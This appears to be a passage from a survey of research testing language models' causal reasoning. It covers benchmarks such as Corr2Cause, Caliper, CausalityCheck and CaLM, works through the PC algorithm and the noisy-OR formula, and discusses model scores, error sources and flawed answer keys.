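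Lee and colleagues checked this by removing the instruction to ignore prior knowledge for GPT-5-mini on a tenth of the questions. Its overall score rose from 38.6% to 54.3%, and its score on the first kind of question rose from 25.9% to 58.7%. The benchmark therefore largely measures how a model responds to that instruction. The question about direction is more informative, because models can answer it from knowledge of economics and it has three possible answers. GPT-5-mini answered 74.6% of the direction questions correctly when it could use what it knew, on a set from which the researchers had removed the easiest items.

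### When a passage contradicts what the model believes

Many passages describe events out of order or describe atypical events, which makes their causes harder to identify. A news report often starts with the outcome and explains it afterwards. A passage may also describe an exception, such as a patient who felt better after losing sleep. A good reader relies on what the text says in both cases. Chi and colleagues predicted that models would struggle when events are out of order, because models learn by predicting the next word, and the order of words in a sentence need not match the order of cause and effect.

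Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, tested both cases by having a model write short stories about chains of events. In one chain, an art exhibition leads to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser. The forward version tells these events in order. The reverse version opens with the fundraiser, says that the wine tasting made it possible, and mentions the exhibition last. Both versions state the causes explicitly. Three graduate students who saw only the stories recovered the correct chain in more than 98% of 150 cases.

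The main results are for GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. It answered questions about pairs of events well when a story told events in order, but much worse when the story told them in reverse. Asking it to reason step by step or giving it worked examples hardly helped. In the reversed stories, accuracy also fell as the chain grew from 4 events towards 20.

To create a conflict with prior knowledge, the researchers put events together in unlikely ways. In one story, a stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which makes a woman unusually cheerful, which improves her thinking. Asked whether the job led to her happiness, a reader of the story should say yes, although stressful jobs don't usually make people happy. The researchers repeated the test with causal claims from CauseNet, a large collection extracted from Wikipedia and other web pages. About 5% of those relations conflicted with what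 the model considered typical, such as a chain from the erosion of a stream's banks to higher prices. The results were:

| Story | Does the model's prior knowledge conflict with it? | Direct answer | Step by step | Answer read from the model's graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | No | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Written by a model | Yes | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Sentences from the web | No | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
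| Sentences from the web | Yes | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

For the last column, the researchers asked the model to write out the whole causal graph of the story, and an ordinary program then followed the arrows to get the answer. This almost removed the effect of prior knowledge and made the reverse stories as easy as the forward ones, so the model could evidently extract the causes from the text. When the researchers gave the model both its own graph and the story and asked again, the gain on reverse stories disappeared. They think that building a graph forces the model to go through the whole story, while a direct question lets it fall back on a shortcut.

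Part of the gap may come from the questions. People don't always accept that if A causes B and B causes C, then A "causes" C. Somebody who has understood the story may still hesitate to say that erosion of a stream bank causes higher prices. The graduate students scored 98% on rebuilding the chains, a task GPT-4o also did well, so their score doesn't show how people would answer the questions about pairs. This explanation is weaker for the reverse stories, because the same kind of question was easy when the events came in order.

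Stories with more complicated structures, in which one event had several effects or several events had a common effect, caused less trouble. They lowered accuracy only slightly, and extracting a graph did not help much. The study also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, so the sizes of these gaps apply to models from 2024. Anyone using a newer model to analyse an unusual case can still ask for the causal graph first and read the answer from it.

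### Replacing familiar words with symbols

*Caliper* (Yu and Zhou, 2026) removes prior knowledge from the question. It takes problems from CLadder, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions that supply probabilities, and replaces variable names such as "smoking" and "cancer" with X1 and X2. The numbers and the right answer stay the same, so someone who works from the numbers should do equally well on both versions.

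The models did worse on questions about interventions. The average score of five small models fell from 61.8% to 54.2%, and the average for nine large ones fell from 64.2% to 57.5%. The small models' scores fell most on subjects where people have strong beliefs, by 21.3 percentage points on questions about vaccines and 12.1 on smoking. Their scores rose on questions about water. Their scores barely fell on questions about association.

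In one problem, an alarm rings with probability 42% for people who don't drink coffee and 66% for people who do, and the question is whether drinking coffee increases the chance of a ringing alarm. Qwen2.5-14B correctly answered yes, with almost 100% confidence. When the question was changed to whether "X2 coffee" increases the chance of "ringing X1", the answer still followed from the numbers, but the model answered no, with 55% confidence.

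That example also shows a weakness of the method, because "X2 coffee" is not English. Yu and Zhou argue that clumsy wording cannot explain most of the drop, since there was no drop on CLadder problems that already used nonsense words. But the small models that still gave varied answers on those problems were scoring near 50%, the level of guessing, so their scores had almost no room to fall.

The drops were much larger on two other tests. On CRASS, which asks what would have happened in an imagined situation, the nine large models fell from 91.6% to 62.0%, and on e-CARE they fell from 81.1% to 63.0%. These tests supply no probabilities or causal graph, so after Yu and Zhou replaced all the nouns, a person would often be unable to tell which option was more sensible. The results show that models use word meanings to answer questions about everyday life, as people do.

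CLadder is the fairer comparison, and the effect there is moderate. The models also had to answer in a single word, without any working. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lost only 3.2 points on CLadder. Yu and Zhou limit their conclusion to this direct form of questioning and leave open what training or other prompts could achieve.

### Reporting causes that are not there

Models also make mistakes when a passage contains no causal link. Zhao and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, *Is ChatGPT a good causal reasoner?*, in which GPT models often identified one event as the cause of another when it was not. A possible reason is that writers mark causes with expressions like "therefore" and "led to" but rarely say that two events were unrelated, so training text contains many examples of causes and few of their absence. Later work that Zhao and colleagues review found the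 problem worse in models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, which are very small by current standards.

*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2024) reports a related error, the illusion of causality, which is the belief that one event causes another when the two are unrelated. People often make this mistake about remedies. If 80 of 100 patients recover with a remedy and 80 of 100 recover without it, the remedy has done nothing, but the 80 recoveries among those who took it are easy to notice. The models showed a strong illusion of causality. On a type of task where the illusion is common in news writing, they were about as biased as people are in experiments. The paper adds that measures designed for people may not suit language models, which could explain part of the result.

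Some models instead under-report causal links. Models from Alibaba's Qwen family often say that a passage contains too little information when it does support a causal link, according to Zhao and colleagues. Chi and colleagues also found few false reports in one version of CausalProbe, where between one and four of the options could be right. When they accepted answers that left out right options but included no wrong ones, GPT scored about 75% and Claude about 85%. The models missed causes more often than they reported false ones. A fixed correction, such as discounting every causal claim a model makes, would therefore help with some models and make the results worse for others.

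### Two possible causes of one effect

The tests so far mostly ask for a yes or no. People often need something finer, such as how likely a cause is once they have learned something else. Take the collider from the earlier example, where poor cleaning and a faulty immune response can each cause gum disease. Suppose that a fifth of people have each problem, independently of the other. A common formula for such cases, called a noisy-OR, is:

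P(E=1 | C₁, C₂) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

Here E is the effect, and C₁ and C₂ are 1 if that cause is present and 0 if it isn't. The strengths m₁ and m₂ are the chances that each cause produces the effect by itself. The background rate b covers all unmentioned causes. With b = 0.1 and both strengths at 0.8, gum disease occurs in 10% of people with neither cause, 82% of people with one and 96.4% of people with both.

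Suppose a patient has gum disease. Before we know how well the patient cleans their teeth, the chance of an immune fault is about 47%, up from 20% in the whole population. If we learn that the patient cleans well, the chance rises to 67%. Among 1,000 people who clean well, 200 have the fault and 164 of those get the disease, as do 80 of the other 800, so the chance of a fault is 164/244. If we learn instead that the patient cleans badly, the chance falls to 23%. Among 1,000 people who clean badly, 193 of the 200 with the fault get the disease, as do 656 of the other 800, so the chance is 193/849. Poor cleaning already accounts for the disease, so there is less reason to suspect the immune system. Psychologists call this explaining away, and its size here is 0.67 − 0.23 = 0.44.

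*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 models with 48 New York University students on 11 judgments of this kind. The stories concerned the economy, the weather and society. Each described two causes that could independently produce an effect, along with some observations, and the models and students answered with a probability from 0 to 100. Because the stories supplied no probabilities, there was no single right answer, so the researchers checked whether the answers were consistent with one another.

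The students showed explaining away of only about 0.1, far less than most models. Unlike most models, they also let one cause affect their estimate of the other when they knew nothing about the effect, although the story said that the causes were independent. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), an earlier study that compared four models with the same group of students, found that GPT-4o explained away most strongly, while Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 did not explain away at all.

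The gap between the models and the students may reflect different assumptions rather than better reasoning by the models. When Dettki and colleagues fitted the noisy-OR formula to the answers, they found that most models treated the stated causes as strong and assumed few other causes. The students allowed more for causes not mentioned in the story, and that alone can shrink explaining away. If we raise b to 0.3 and lower both strengths to 0.5, the same calculation gives 0.35 − 0.24 = 0.11, close to the students' figure. The instructions left open whether other causes were possible, so both readings are defensible. The students also linked causes that the story described as independent, which is harder to defend.

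The models' reading could be more dangerous in practice. A doctor who assumes that the two causes in the notes are the only ones will stop looking too early. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the extreme, treating the stated causes as sufficient and giving almost no weight to background causes.

Dettki and colleagues also replaced the familiar names with random strings of characters and added irrelevant sentences. The irrelevant text made many models explain away less and treat independent causes as linked more often, but step-by-step reasoning largely reversed both effects. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in nearly the same way under all conditions, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was much less stable when it answered without step-by-step reasoning. The students did not take the altered versions, so it is unknown how much the extra text would have confused them. The study also covers only this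 one causal structure.

### Judging somebody else's causal chain

Recent models answered the simple news questions in CausalityCheck without difficulty, but Li and colleagues also built harder tasks from the same passages. In one, the model decides whether the passage contains enough information to answer the question. GPT-5 created the unanswerable cases by deleting a key cause. In another, the model reads a causal chain and says whether it is correct. In a third, the model chooses one of four labels, from "correct and reliable" to "incorrect and unreliable". Graduate students checked the items, and 8,920 remained.

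| | Original question | Enough information? | Is this chain correct? | Four labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.8% | 82.3% | 59.5% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 99.9% | 85.5% | 56.0% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5 | 99.5% | 86.1% | 49.3% | 35.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 98.8% | 79.4% | 48.6% | 34.1% |
| Grok 4 | 99.4% | 71.7% | 76.8% | 34.6% |

The low scores in the last column are not strong evidence, because the line between "correct" and "correct but prone to error" is vague, and annotators agreed less about these labels than about any others. The third column is more worrying because annotators agreed well about the chains, yet GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly what guessing would give, about 50%. A model can evidently pick the right cause from a list and still miss an error in someone's account of how that cause led to the effect.

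However, the paper's opening example contradicts its own point. The paper warns against concluding that hair loss improves performance, but the causal chain it presents as correct runs from long working hours to hair loss to good performance, which makes hair loss a cause of performance. A sensible graph would have separate arrows from working hours to hair loss and to performance.

Li and colleagues found that invented names raised average scores, which seems to contradict Caliper. They conclude that models attend more closely to the passage when it lacks familiar names, but the detailed scores only partly support this. GPT-5.1's gain came entirely from the four vague labels, where its score rose from 36% to 60%, while its score on judging chains fell from 60% to 54%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on the chains from 48% to 93%, but no other recent model showed a similar gain. The two studies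 also differ in how much they replaced. Caliper replaced every variable name, in problems where common sense often pointed to the right answer, while CausalityCheck replaced one name and left the rest of the passage readable. Familiar words help when common sense agrees with the answer and can mislead when it doesn't, as in the stories about stressful jobs.

Several recent models still did worse when a passage was reworded. When Li and colleagues paraphrased a passage without changing its content, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on judging whether there was enough information fell from 86% to 70%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 85% to 69% and Grok 4's from 78% to 49%. GPT-5.1 lost less than two points. The models' weaknesses were different on the chains, where Grok 4 was the best of the 18 and scored between 73% and 80% in every version. Neither failure affected all of the newest models in the test, which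 date from November 2025.

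## Inferring causes from stated correlations

Test-writers can prevent a model from relying on general knowledge or a story by calling the variables A, B and C and stating only which of them are correlated. The model then has to say which causal claims follow. A claim follows only if it is true in every causal graph that would produce those correlations, so finding one plausible graph is not enough. Statisticians have had a procedure for this since the early 1990s, the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. Much of the recent research tests whether a language model can carry it out.

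### The PC algorithm

1. Draw a link between every pair of variables.
2. Delete the link between two variables if they are independent, either outright or when we hold some other variables fixed. Note which variables we held fixed.
3. Look for two unlinked variables that both link to a third. If the third was not among the variables we held fixed to make them independent, it is a collider, so point both arrows at it.
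4. Direct any other link that can now go only one way, because the opposite direction would create a loop or a new collider.
5. Leave the remaining links undirected. A claim follows if it is true for every way of directing them that creates no loop and no new collider.

Suppose A and B are independent, but each correlates with C. We delete the link between A and B and keep the other two, which leaves four possible graphs:

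A → C → B

A ← C ← B

A ← C → B

A → C ← B

In the first three cases, A and B would be correlated through C. They are independent only in the last, so A and B both cause C.

Now suppose A and B are correlated but become independent given C, meaning the correlation disappears among cases with the same value of C. We delete the same link and get the same four graphs. We can rule out the collider, because in that graph A and B are independent without taking C into account. The other three graphs all fit, but they have no arrow in common, so we can't tell which way either remaining link points. We can still conclude that neither A nor B directly causes the other.

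Step 4 needs a fourth variable, so we add D to the first case. D correlates with the other three variables but becomes independent of both A and B given C. D is then linked only to C. If that link pointed from D to C, A and D would form a new collider at C, so they would be independent when C isn't held fixed. But they are correlated, so C causes D. An early mistake can make the later steps fail. For example, if we forget to delete the link between A and B, we find no collider at C and can't direct any of the links.

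These conclusions assume that there are no hidden common causes. If there were, A and C could share one and B and C another, which would produce the correlations of the first case without A or B affecting C. The conclusions also assume faithfulness, which fails when effects happen to cancel out. For example, exercise might lower weight directly but also raise appetite, which raises weight by exactly as much. Exercise and weight would then be uncorrelated, while each correlated with appetite. The algorithm would return weight as a cause of appetite, when it is actually an effect of appetite.

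The work grows quickly with the number of variables. Each of the three pairs in a three-variable graph can have no arrow or an arrow in either direction, which gives 27 combinations. Two are loops, so 25 graphs are possible. There are 543 graphs on four variables, 29,281 on five and 3,781,503 on six. The algorithm avoids listing the graphs, but it still needs the independence facts. Three variables allow six possible independence statements, since we can check each pair with or without holding the third fixed. Six variables allow 240.

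### Corr2Cause in 2023

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, built a benchmark of such problems called Corr2Cause. They generated all graphs with two to six variables, treating graphs that differ only in their labels as the same, and grouped those that imply the same independences. For each group, a program wrote out the correlations and independences in English. It then made six kinds of claim about pairs of variables: that one directly or indirectly causes the other (in either direction), that they have a common cause, or that they have a common effect. The right answer is "yes" if the claim is true in every graph in the group and "no" otherwise. Claims that the correlations leave open are therefore marked "no" along with false ones, so the benchmark does not test abstention separately.

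About 85% of the answers in the test set are "no", so a model can get 85% right by always answering "no". Jin and colleagues therefore used an F1 score for the "yes" answers, which penalises both wrong and missed ones. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-4 scored 29.1, compared with 20.4 for random guessing and about 26.4 for always answering "yes". The best of the 17 models, a small one called BART MNLI, scored 33.4.

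GPT-4 seems to have based its answers mainly on the kind of claim. It never said that one variable directly caused another. Its published scores imply that it said "yes" to about 86% of the claims about a common cause, although only about a tenth of those claims were true. The prompt told it to answer in one word, so it couldn't write out the steps of the algorithm. But giving the older GPT-3.5 two examples and asking it to think step by step raised its score only from 21.7 to 25.4.

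Fine-tuning, or further training, on about 200,000 questions from the same generator produced high scores, but they fell sharply when the questions were reworded or the letters in them changed. RoBERTa-Large MNLI, another small model, reached 94.7. Its score fell to 55.5 when the researchers reworded the claims, for example from "directly causes" to "directly affects", and to 67.9 when they instead reversed the alphabet, so that A, B and C became Z, Y and X. GPT-2 Large fell from 94.3 to 32.0 on the renamed questions. The right answers don't depend on the letters, so the models had evidently learned shortcuts. One available shortcut was that claims containing the phrase "a cause for" usually had the answer "no".

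### Reasoning models and prompts in stages

In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) gave models a procedure to follow instead of training them on the answers. They split the PC algorithm into eight questions, each with worked examples, and usually passed only the answer from each question to the next. All five models they tested improved, and the gains remained when variables were renamed or problems were reworded. Most scores were still below 50.

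The larger change came with reasoning models. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, tested OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 in two ways. In the first, a single prompt outlined the algorithm and asked for the final answer. In the second, four separate prompts asked for the links, the colliders, the remaining directions and the verdict on the claim. Between prompts, ordinary software converted each answer into a standard format for the next. The F1 scores were:

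| | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt: final answer | 64.6 | 66.3 |
| Four prompts: links | 100 | 100 |
| Four prompts: colliders | 99 | 99 |
| Four prompts: remaining directions | 90 | 95 |
| Four prompts: final answer | 79.8 | 83.8 |

Splitting the task added more than 15 points for both models, but it also made them write about three times as much text, which may explain some of the gain.

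Reasoning training accounts for only part of the rise from GPT-4's 29.1 to o3-mini's 66.3, because o3-mini's prompt mentioned the algorithm and GPT-4's did not. Without that help, newer models can score about as low as GPT-4. In *Structured Thinking Matters* (Sun, Nogueira and Silva, 2025), the reasoning model Qwen3-32B scored 32.7 when asked directly and 48.3 when it first wrote the stated correlations as a graph. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores between 22 and 35 for five models with up to 32 billion parameters.

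Dai and colleagues also trained three of the smaller models on 18 kinds of causal question, none of which involved inferring a graph from correlations. The models' scores on Corr2Cause rose, in the best case from 32.3 to 47.7. Some of the skill appears to transfer from other causal problems, although 47.7 is far below what the larger reasoning models score when the prompt includes the algorithm.

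### Writing down the graph first

Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026), in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, reduced the procedure to two steps. The model first works out the graph itself and fills in a form with the links, the colliders, and the directed and undirected edges. It then gets the form back and judges the claim. For comparison, the researchers gave the same models instructions for the PC algorithm and asked for an answer in one step.

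| F1 score | Instructions only | Graph first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.2 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (mean of three runs) | 77.5 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 75.9 | 85.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 85.4 | 87.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 85.4 | 88.6 |

One of their examples has five variables. A and B are independent, C and E are independent given A and B, and D is independent of both B and E given A and C, which leaves six links. A and B have no link, so they form colliders at C and at E. C must cause D, because the reverse would create a new collider. A must then cause D, because the reverse would create a loop. So A and C have a common effect, D. With instructions only, Qwen3.5-27B wrote 47,000 characters and got this wrong. It considered the path B → E ← A – D and treated A as the collider instead of E, so it deleted the link between A and D and lost the common effect. When it had to fill in the form, the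 same model got the graph and the answer right.

The comparison is not entirely fair, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, because the instructions-only prompt left out the condition in step 3 about which variables were held fixed. A model that followed that prompt literally would find a collider in the second three-variable case above, where there is none. The model did worse when it wrote its analysis as ordinary prose before answering than when it wrote no separate analysis (67.6 against 73.0 in the same run), but the prompt for this contained the same faulty rule. The rule doesn't seem to explain everything, since Qwen3.6-27B scored only 74.5 when given the graph method's instructions without having to write down a graph.

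Unlike the fine-tuned models of 2023, Qwen3.5-27B did almost as well on altered questions. In one run, the graph method scored 86.4 on the original test, 82.8 with renamed variables and 84.2 with reworded claims. The method also worked on random graphs with seven variables, which are larger than any in Corr2Cause. Half the answers were "yes", and the model got 92.3% right, compared with 54.7% when it had only the instructions. On graphs with eight variables, it found only 12 of the 20 true claims. The tests on larger graphs were small, and the researchers ran them once.

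A version of the newer GPT-5.6 got 90.8% of the original questions right using the graph method. That figure includes 64 questions counted as wrong because the model never reached the second step. It answered about 96% of the rest correctly.

### Where the errors arise

Different models fail at different steps. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, often failed at the first real step, deleting links. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar found that it tended to delete a link only if the question stated several independences for that pair, although one is enough. They gave about 100 questions on which Llama had made such errors to a reasoning model built from it, and the reasoning model got all the links right. It kept returning to links it had already considered, and took 66 small steps on average.

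DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini made almost no mistakes with links and colliders, as the table of their scores shows. They lost points when they worked out the remaining directions, and lost more at the final answer. The last drop may come from earlier errors rather than from misreading their own graphs, since each stage starts from the output of the one before. Many graphs can contain errors even when the score for individual arrows is high. In one of the audits by Sun and colleagues, the arrows had an F1 score of 90, but only 76% of the graphs were completely right.

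Sun and colleagues tested whether Qwen3.5-27B's errors came from building a graph or from reading it by replacing its graphs with correct ones on 128 questions. Its accuracy rose from 93.0% to 96.9%. The whole improvement came from six questions for which the model had produced no usable graph, and its answers to the other 122 did not change. In a full run of the test, 945 of its 1,162 graphs were internally consistent, and 98.4% of those implied the right answer. So most of the remaining errors arise before the model judges the claim, but some are failures to produce a complete graph rather than mistakes about causes.

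In eight of 32 errors that the researchers picked to illustrate different kinds of failure, the model misread a correct graph. In another six, it chose a direction for a link that could have gone either way. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026) reports the same tendency in models that can also run experiments. They assign directions to too many links, whereas the PC algorithm assigns too few.

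### A claimed proof that prompting cannot work

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, argue that neither fine-tuning nor prompting can make a language model reliable at this task. They prove that when a model represents a right and a wrong answer almost identically, its scores for them differ by at most Bκ√(2δ). Here δ measures how different the two representations are, and κ and B are upper bounds on the size of the representations and of the model's weights. As the number of variables grows, δ shrinks, and so does the margin by which the model can score the right answer higher. The proof assumes that the model behaves like a simple scoring rule and that training hardly changes its internal representations.

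The mathematics of the bound is straightforward, but its application here is doubtful. Roy and Parbhoo use the graphs V₁ → V₂ → V₃ and V₁ ← V₂ → V₃ as an example, and say they need opposite answers. Both graphs produce the same correlations, so every Corr2Cause question has the same answer for both. Their own test goes up to 24 variables, but the right answer to every question is "no", so a program that always says "no" would score perfectly. Their remedy is to ask the language model what would happen under various interventions and combine its replies. No one carries out the interventions, so the replies cannot add any information that the stated correlations lack. Several models also score above 85 through prompting alone, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that prompting must fail.

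### Does following the algorithm count?

A model that follows the PC algorithm is applying causal rules, though a sceptic could say it is only moving symbols around. A short computer program can run the algorithm without error, and the steps would work just as well if "causes" were a made-up word. But the same is true of the backdoor formula in the hospital example, and of a statistics student who uses either method.

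Recall explains the recent results poorly. The answers stay correct when the names and wording change, and some of the larger graphs came from outside the benchmark. Sun and colleagues hid the original question from Qwen3.5-27B and gave it only a claim and a graph. When they replaced the graph with one that made the opposite answer correct, the model changed its answer in 173 of 192 cases. This behaviour does not fit the "causal parrots" conjecture of Zečević and colleagues.

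A stronger objection is that the researchers supplied the method. When they removed the explanation of the algorithm and asked only for a causal analysis in the same format, Qwen3.5-27B's score fell from 86.4 to 36.2. The model can reliably apply the rules when it has them, but it did not choose them itself. A person who could solve these problems only by following instructions would understand less than one who knew which method to use and why.

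Corr2Cause is also much easier than finding unknown causes. Its questions present every correlation and independence as fact, while a researcher has to judge from a limited sample whether a weak correlation is real. Each question also begins with the premise that the variables form a "closed system", which rules out hidden causes. A researcher with real data has to decide whether there are any.

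## Calculating the size of an effect

A causal graph shows what affects what, but a hospital also needs to know how large the effects are. Most of the tests in this section give the model a graph and some exact probabilities. The model has to apply causal rules to them, then do the arithmetic to get a number.

### Seven quantities

The size of an effect can mean several things. Let X be smoking, M high blood pressure and Y heart disease, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no. Y₁ is the outcome a person would have if they smoked, and Y₀ the outcome if they didn't. M₁ and M₀ are the values M would have in the same two cases. Y(1, M₀) is the outcome if the person smoked but their blood pressure stayed as it would be without smoking. E means the average over people.

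| Quantity | Question it answers | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect (ATE) | How much more heart disease would there be if everyone smoked than if no one did? | E[Y₁ − Y₀] |
| Controlled direct effect (CDE) | The same, if we also set everyone's blood pressure to one level, m | E[Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)] |
| Natural direct effect (NDE) | What would smoking do if blood pressure stayed as it is without smoking? | E[Y(1, M₀) − Y(0, M₀)] |
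| Natural indirect effect (NIE) | What if no one smoked, but blood pressure changed as if they did? | E[Y(0, M₁) − Y(0, M₀)] |
| Effect of treatment on the treated (ETT) | How much has smoking changed the rate among smokers? | E[Y₁ − Y₀] among people with X=1 |
| Probability of necessity (PN) | Would a smoker with heart disease have escaped it without smoking? | P(Y₀=0) among people with X=1 and Y=1 |
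| Probability of sufficiency (PS) | Would smoking have given heart disease to a healthy non-smoker? | P(Y₁=1) among people with X=0 and Y=0 |

The effect on the treated matters to people looking back on a decision. Shpitser and Pearl (2012), in *Effects of Treatment on the Treated*, give the example of a patient who accepted a painful dose of serum and wonders what the chances of recovery would have been with a lower dose. This quantity differs from the average effect when treated people respond differently from the rest. Suppose the hospital's treatment raised recovery by 0.30 among severe patients and 0.10 among mild ones, instead of 0.20 in both groups. Half of all patients are severe, but 80% of the treated ones are:

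ATE = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20

ETT = 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.26

Even a perfect trial usually gives only upper and lower bounds for the last two quantities in the table, because nobody sees both of a person's potential outcomes. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2024) asks for the lowest possible chance that a poor performer on low pay would have had high pay with excellent performance. In its example, 8.57% of people have low pay, but 5.39% would if everyone performed excellently. Excellent performance would therefore lift at least 3.18% of people out of low pay. All of them must come from the 5.85% who perform poorly and have low pay, so the lower bound is 0.0318 / 0.0585 = 0.5436.

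### How a number goes wrong

A problem from Chen, Chen and Lu, whose 2026 study of training methods came up earlier, has several steps that can fail. Market demand affects stress, partly through work-life balance and physical health. Talent affects market demand, and it also affects stress through the weather. (The links in this problem are deliberately arbitrary.) The question fixes work-life balance at low and health at high, and asks whether low stress would have been more likely if market demand had been low. It supplies these probabilities of low stress:

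| | Demand low | Demand high | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent low (61.88% of cases) | 0.7671 | 0.8770 | −0.1099 |
| Talent high (38.12% of cases) | 0.7114 | 0.8610 | −0.1496 |

Talent is a confounder, so we average the differences over the whole population's mix of talent:

CDE = 0.6188 × (−0.1099) + 0.3812 × (−0.1496) = −0.1250

The answer is no, because low stress would have been less likely.

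A model might ignore the confounder, the mistake that turned 0.20 into −0.04 in the hospital example. It might adjust for the right variable but use the wrong weights; equal weights here give about −0.130. It might multiply incorrectly, or subtract in the opposite order and report 0.1250 instead of −0.1250. It might also calculate the effect correctly but write "12.5 points lower" when the instructions require a decimal in a fixed format. Only the first two are mistakes about causes, but a grader that compares the answer with a stored string gives all five zero.

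### Scores on CaLM

The 2024 paper introduced the CaLM benchmark, which has 126,334 questions on 46 causal tasks in English and Chinese. In the numerical questions, some variables have realistic names and links, others have realistic names but random links, and others have meaningless names such as "kdns". Most of these questions require a yes or no and a number to four decimal places. The prompt illustrates the format with the value 0.1234, which some models copied. Of the 28 models tested, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest on the numerical questions, at 27.0%. It outscored GPT-4, a stronger model, which suggests that the scores partly measured something other than reasoning.

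Chen, Chen and Lu tested models from 2025 on a shorter version of CaLM, told them to think step by step, and counted only exact matches as correct. They also trained a model with 14 billion parameters on CauGym, a dataset they generated the same way as CaLM. The last three columns show this model before training, after a first stage of imitating a small number of worked solutions, and at the end of training.

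| Correct answers (%) | OpenAI o3 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14B, untrained | 14B, first stage | 14B, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATE | 84.0 | 74.0 | 76.0 | 59.4 | 63.4 | 99.0 |
| CDE | 59.0 | 54.0 | 71.0 | 36.4 | 55.0 | 99.4 |
| ETT | 30.0 | 22.0 | 32.0 | 21.0 | 15.6 | 90.0 |
| NDE | 43.0 | 46.0 | 59.0 | 44.2 | 29.4 | 94.0 |
| NIE | 72.0 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 21.2 | 43.4 | 93.0 |
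| PN | 45.0 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 1.4 | 78.8 | 92.8 |
| PS | 55.0 | 80.0 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 71.4 | 86.6 |
| Mean | 55.4 | 57.0 | 44.8 | 27.2 | 51.0 | 93.5 |

The training method made a large difference. After the first stage, imitating 3,500 worked solutions brought the mean to 70.2%. Two methods that learn from prepared examples of good and bad answers reached only 52.4% and 57.4%. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers reached 92.1% with the PPO algorithm and 93.5% with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question and makes the better ones more likely.

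Some of the low scores are doubtful measures of ability. Qwen3-235B got 0.4% of the average-effect questions right and scored zero on four other quantities, yet Dai and colleagues report 60.4% for the far smaller Qwen3-8B on a broader selection of CaLM questions. Qwen3-235B probably had trouble with the answer format or didn't finish its answers.

### The congestion question

OpenAI o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worst on the task of estimating the effect on the treated. The printed example of that task is the earlier traffic congestion problem, which has a faulty answer key. It asks whether cases with low congestion would have been more likely to have high appearance if congestion had been high. The probability of high appearance is 0.4358 with low congestion and 0.0511 with high congestion. Nothing confounds congestion and appearance, so the answer should be "no".

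The right number is less clear because it depends on which level of congestion counts as the treatment. If low congestion is the treatment, the effect on the treated is 0.4358 − 0.0511 = 0.3847. If high congestion is the treatment, the low-congestion cases are untreated, and the effect of treating them is −0.3847. The printed solution uses the first subtraction and then applies a rule that any number above zero means "yes".

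| Way of answering | Number | Word |
|---|---|---|
| New probability minus old, as the question suggests | −0.3847 | No |
| Old probability minus new, then read the question | 0.3847 | No |
| The printed key | 0.3847 | Yes |

In CaLM's own printed example, a child's health is poor with probability 0.1112 if the parents' income is high and 0.2617 if it is low. The question is whether poor health would have been more likely for children of high-income parents if the income had been low. The answer key gives −0.1505 and "yes". The key again subtracts the new probability from the old one, but its "yes" is correct, whereas the rule in the congestion solution would have given "no".

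Chen, Chen and Lu say only that they graded by exact matching, not whether the word, the number or both had to match. If only the number counted, the faulty "yes" did not affect scores, but a model that subtracted in the order implied by the question's wording still got zero.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 65.2% on a version of the test that it had reworded itself, compared with 57.0% on the original. In the congestion problem, it changed "more likely" to "reduced", which makes "yes" the right answer. If similar changes occurred throughout the set, they could explain some of the rise. They would also make the reworded set a strange test of the trained model, which would have to answer "yes" both when asked whether something becomes more likely and when asked whether it becomes less likely.

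### How much is convention?

Leaving out the treated-effect questions narrows the gap between the models only from 38 points to 34, with o3 averaging 59.7% and the trained model 94.1%. But other questions have problems too. CaLM's printed example of a natural direct effect says that "the mediator keeps constant", although its graph has no mediator between the two variables. The expected answer is the difference between two given probabilities, 0.8817 − 0.6940 = 0.1877.

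Dai and colleagues checked 50 CaLM questions by hand, judged four of them ambiguous, and found no wrong answers or missing information. Elsewhere they criticise a CaLM question for omitting the probabilities of a confounder, education, which supposedly affects both income and job title. But the printed graph has no arrow from education to income, so the question can be answered without those probabilities.

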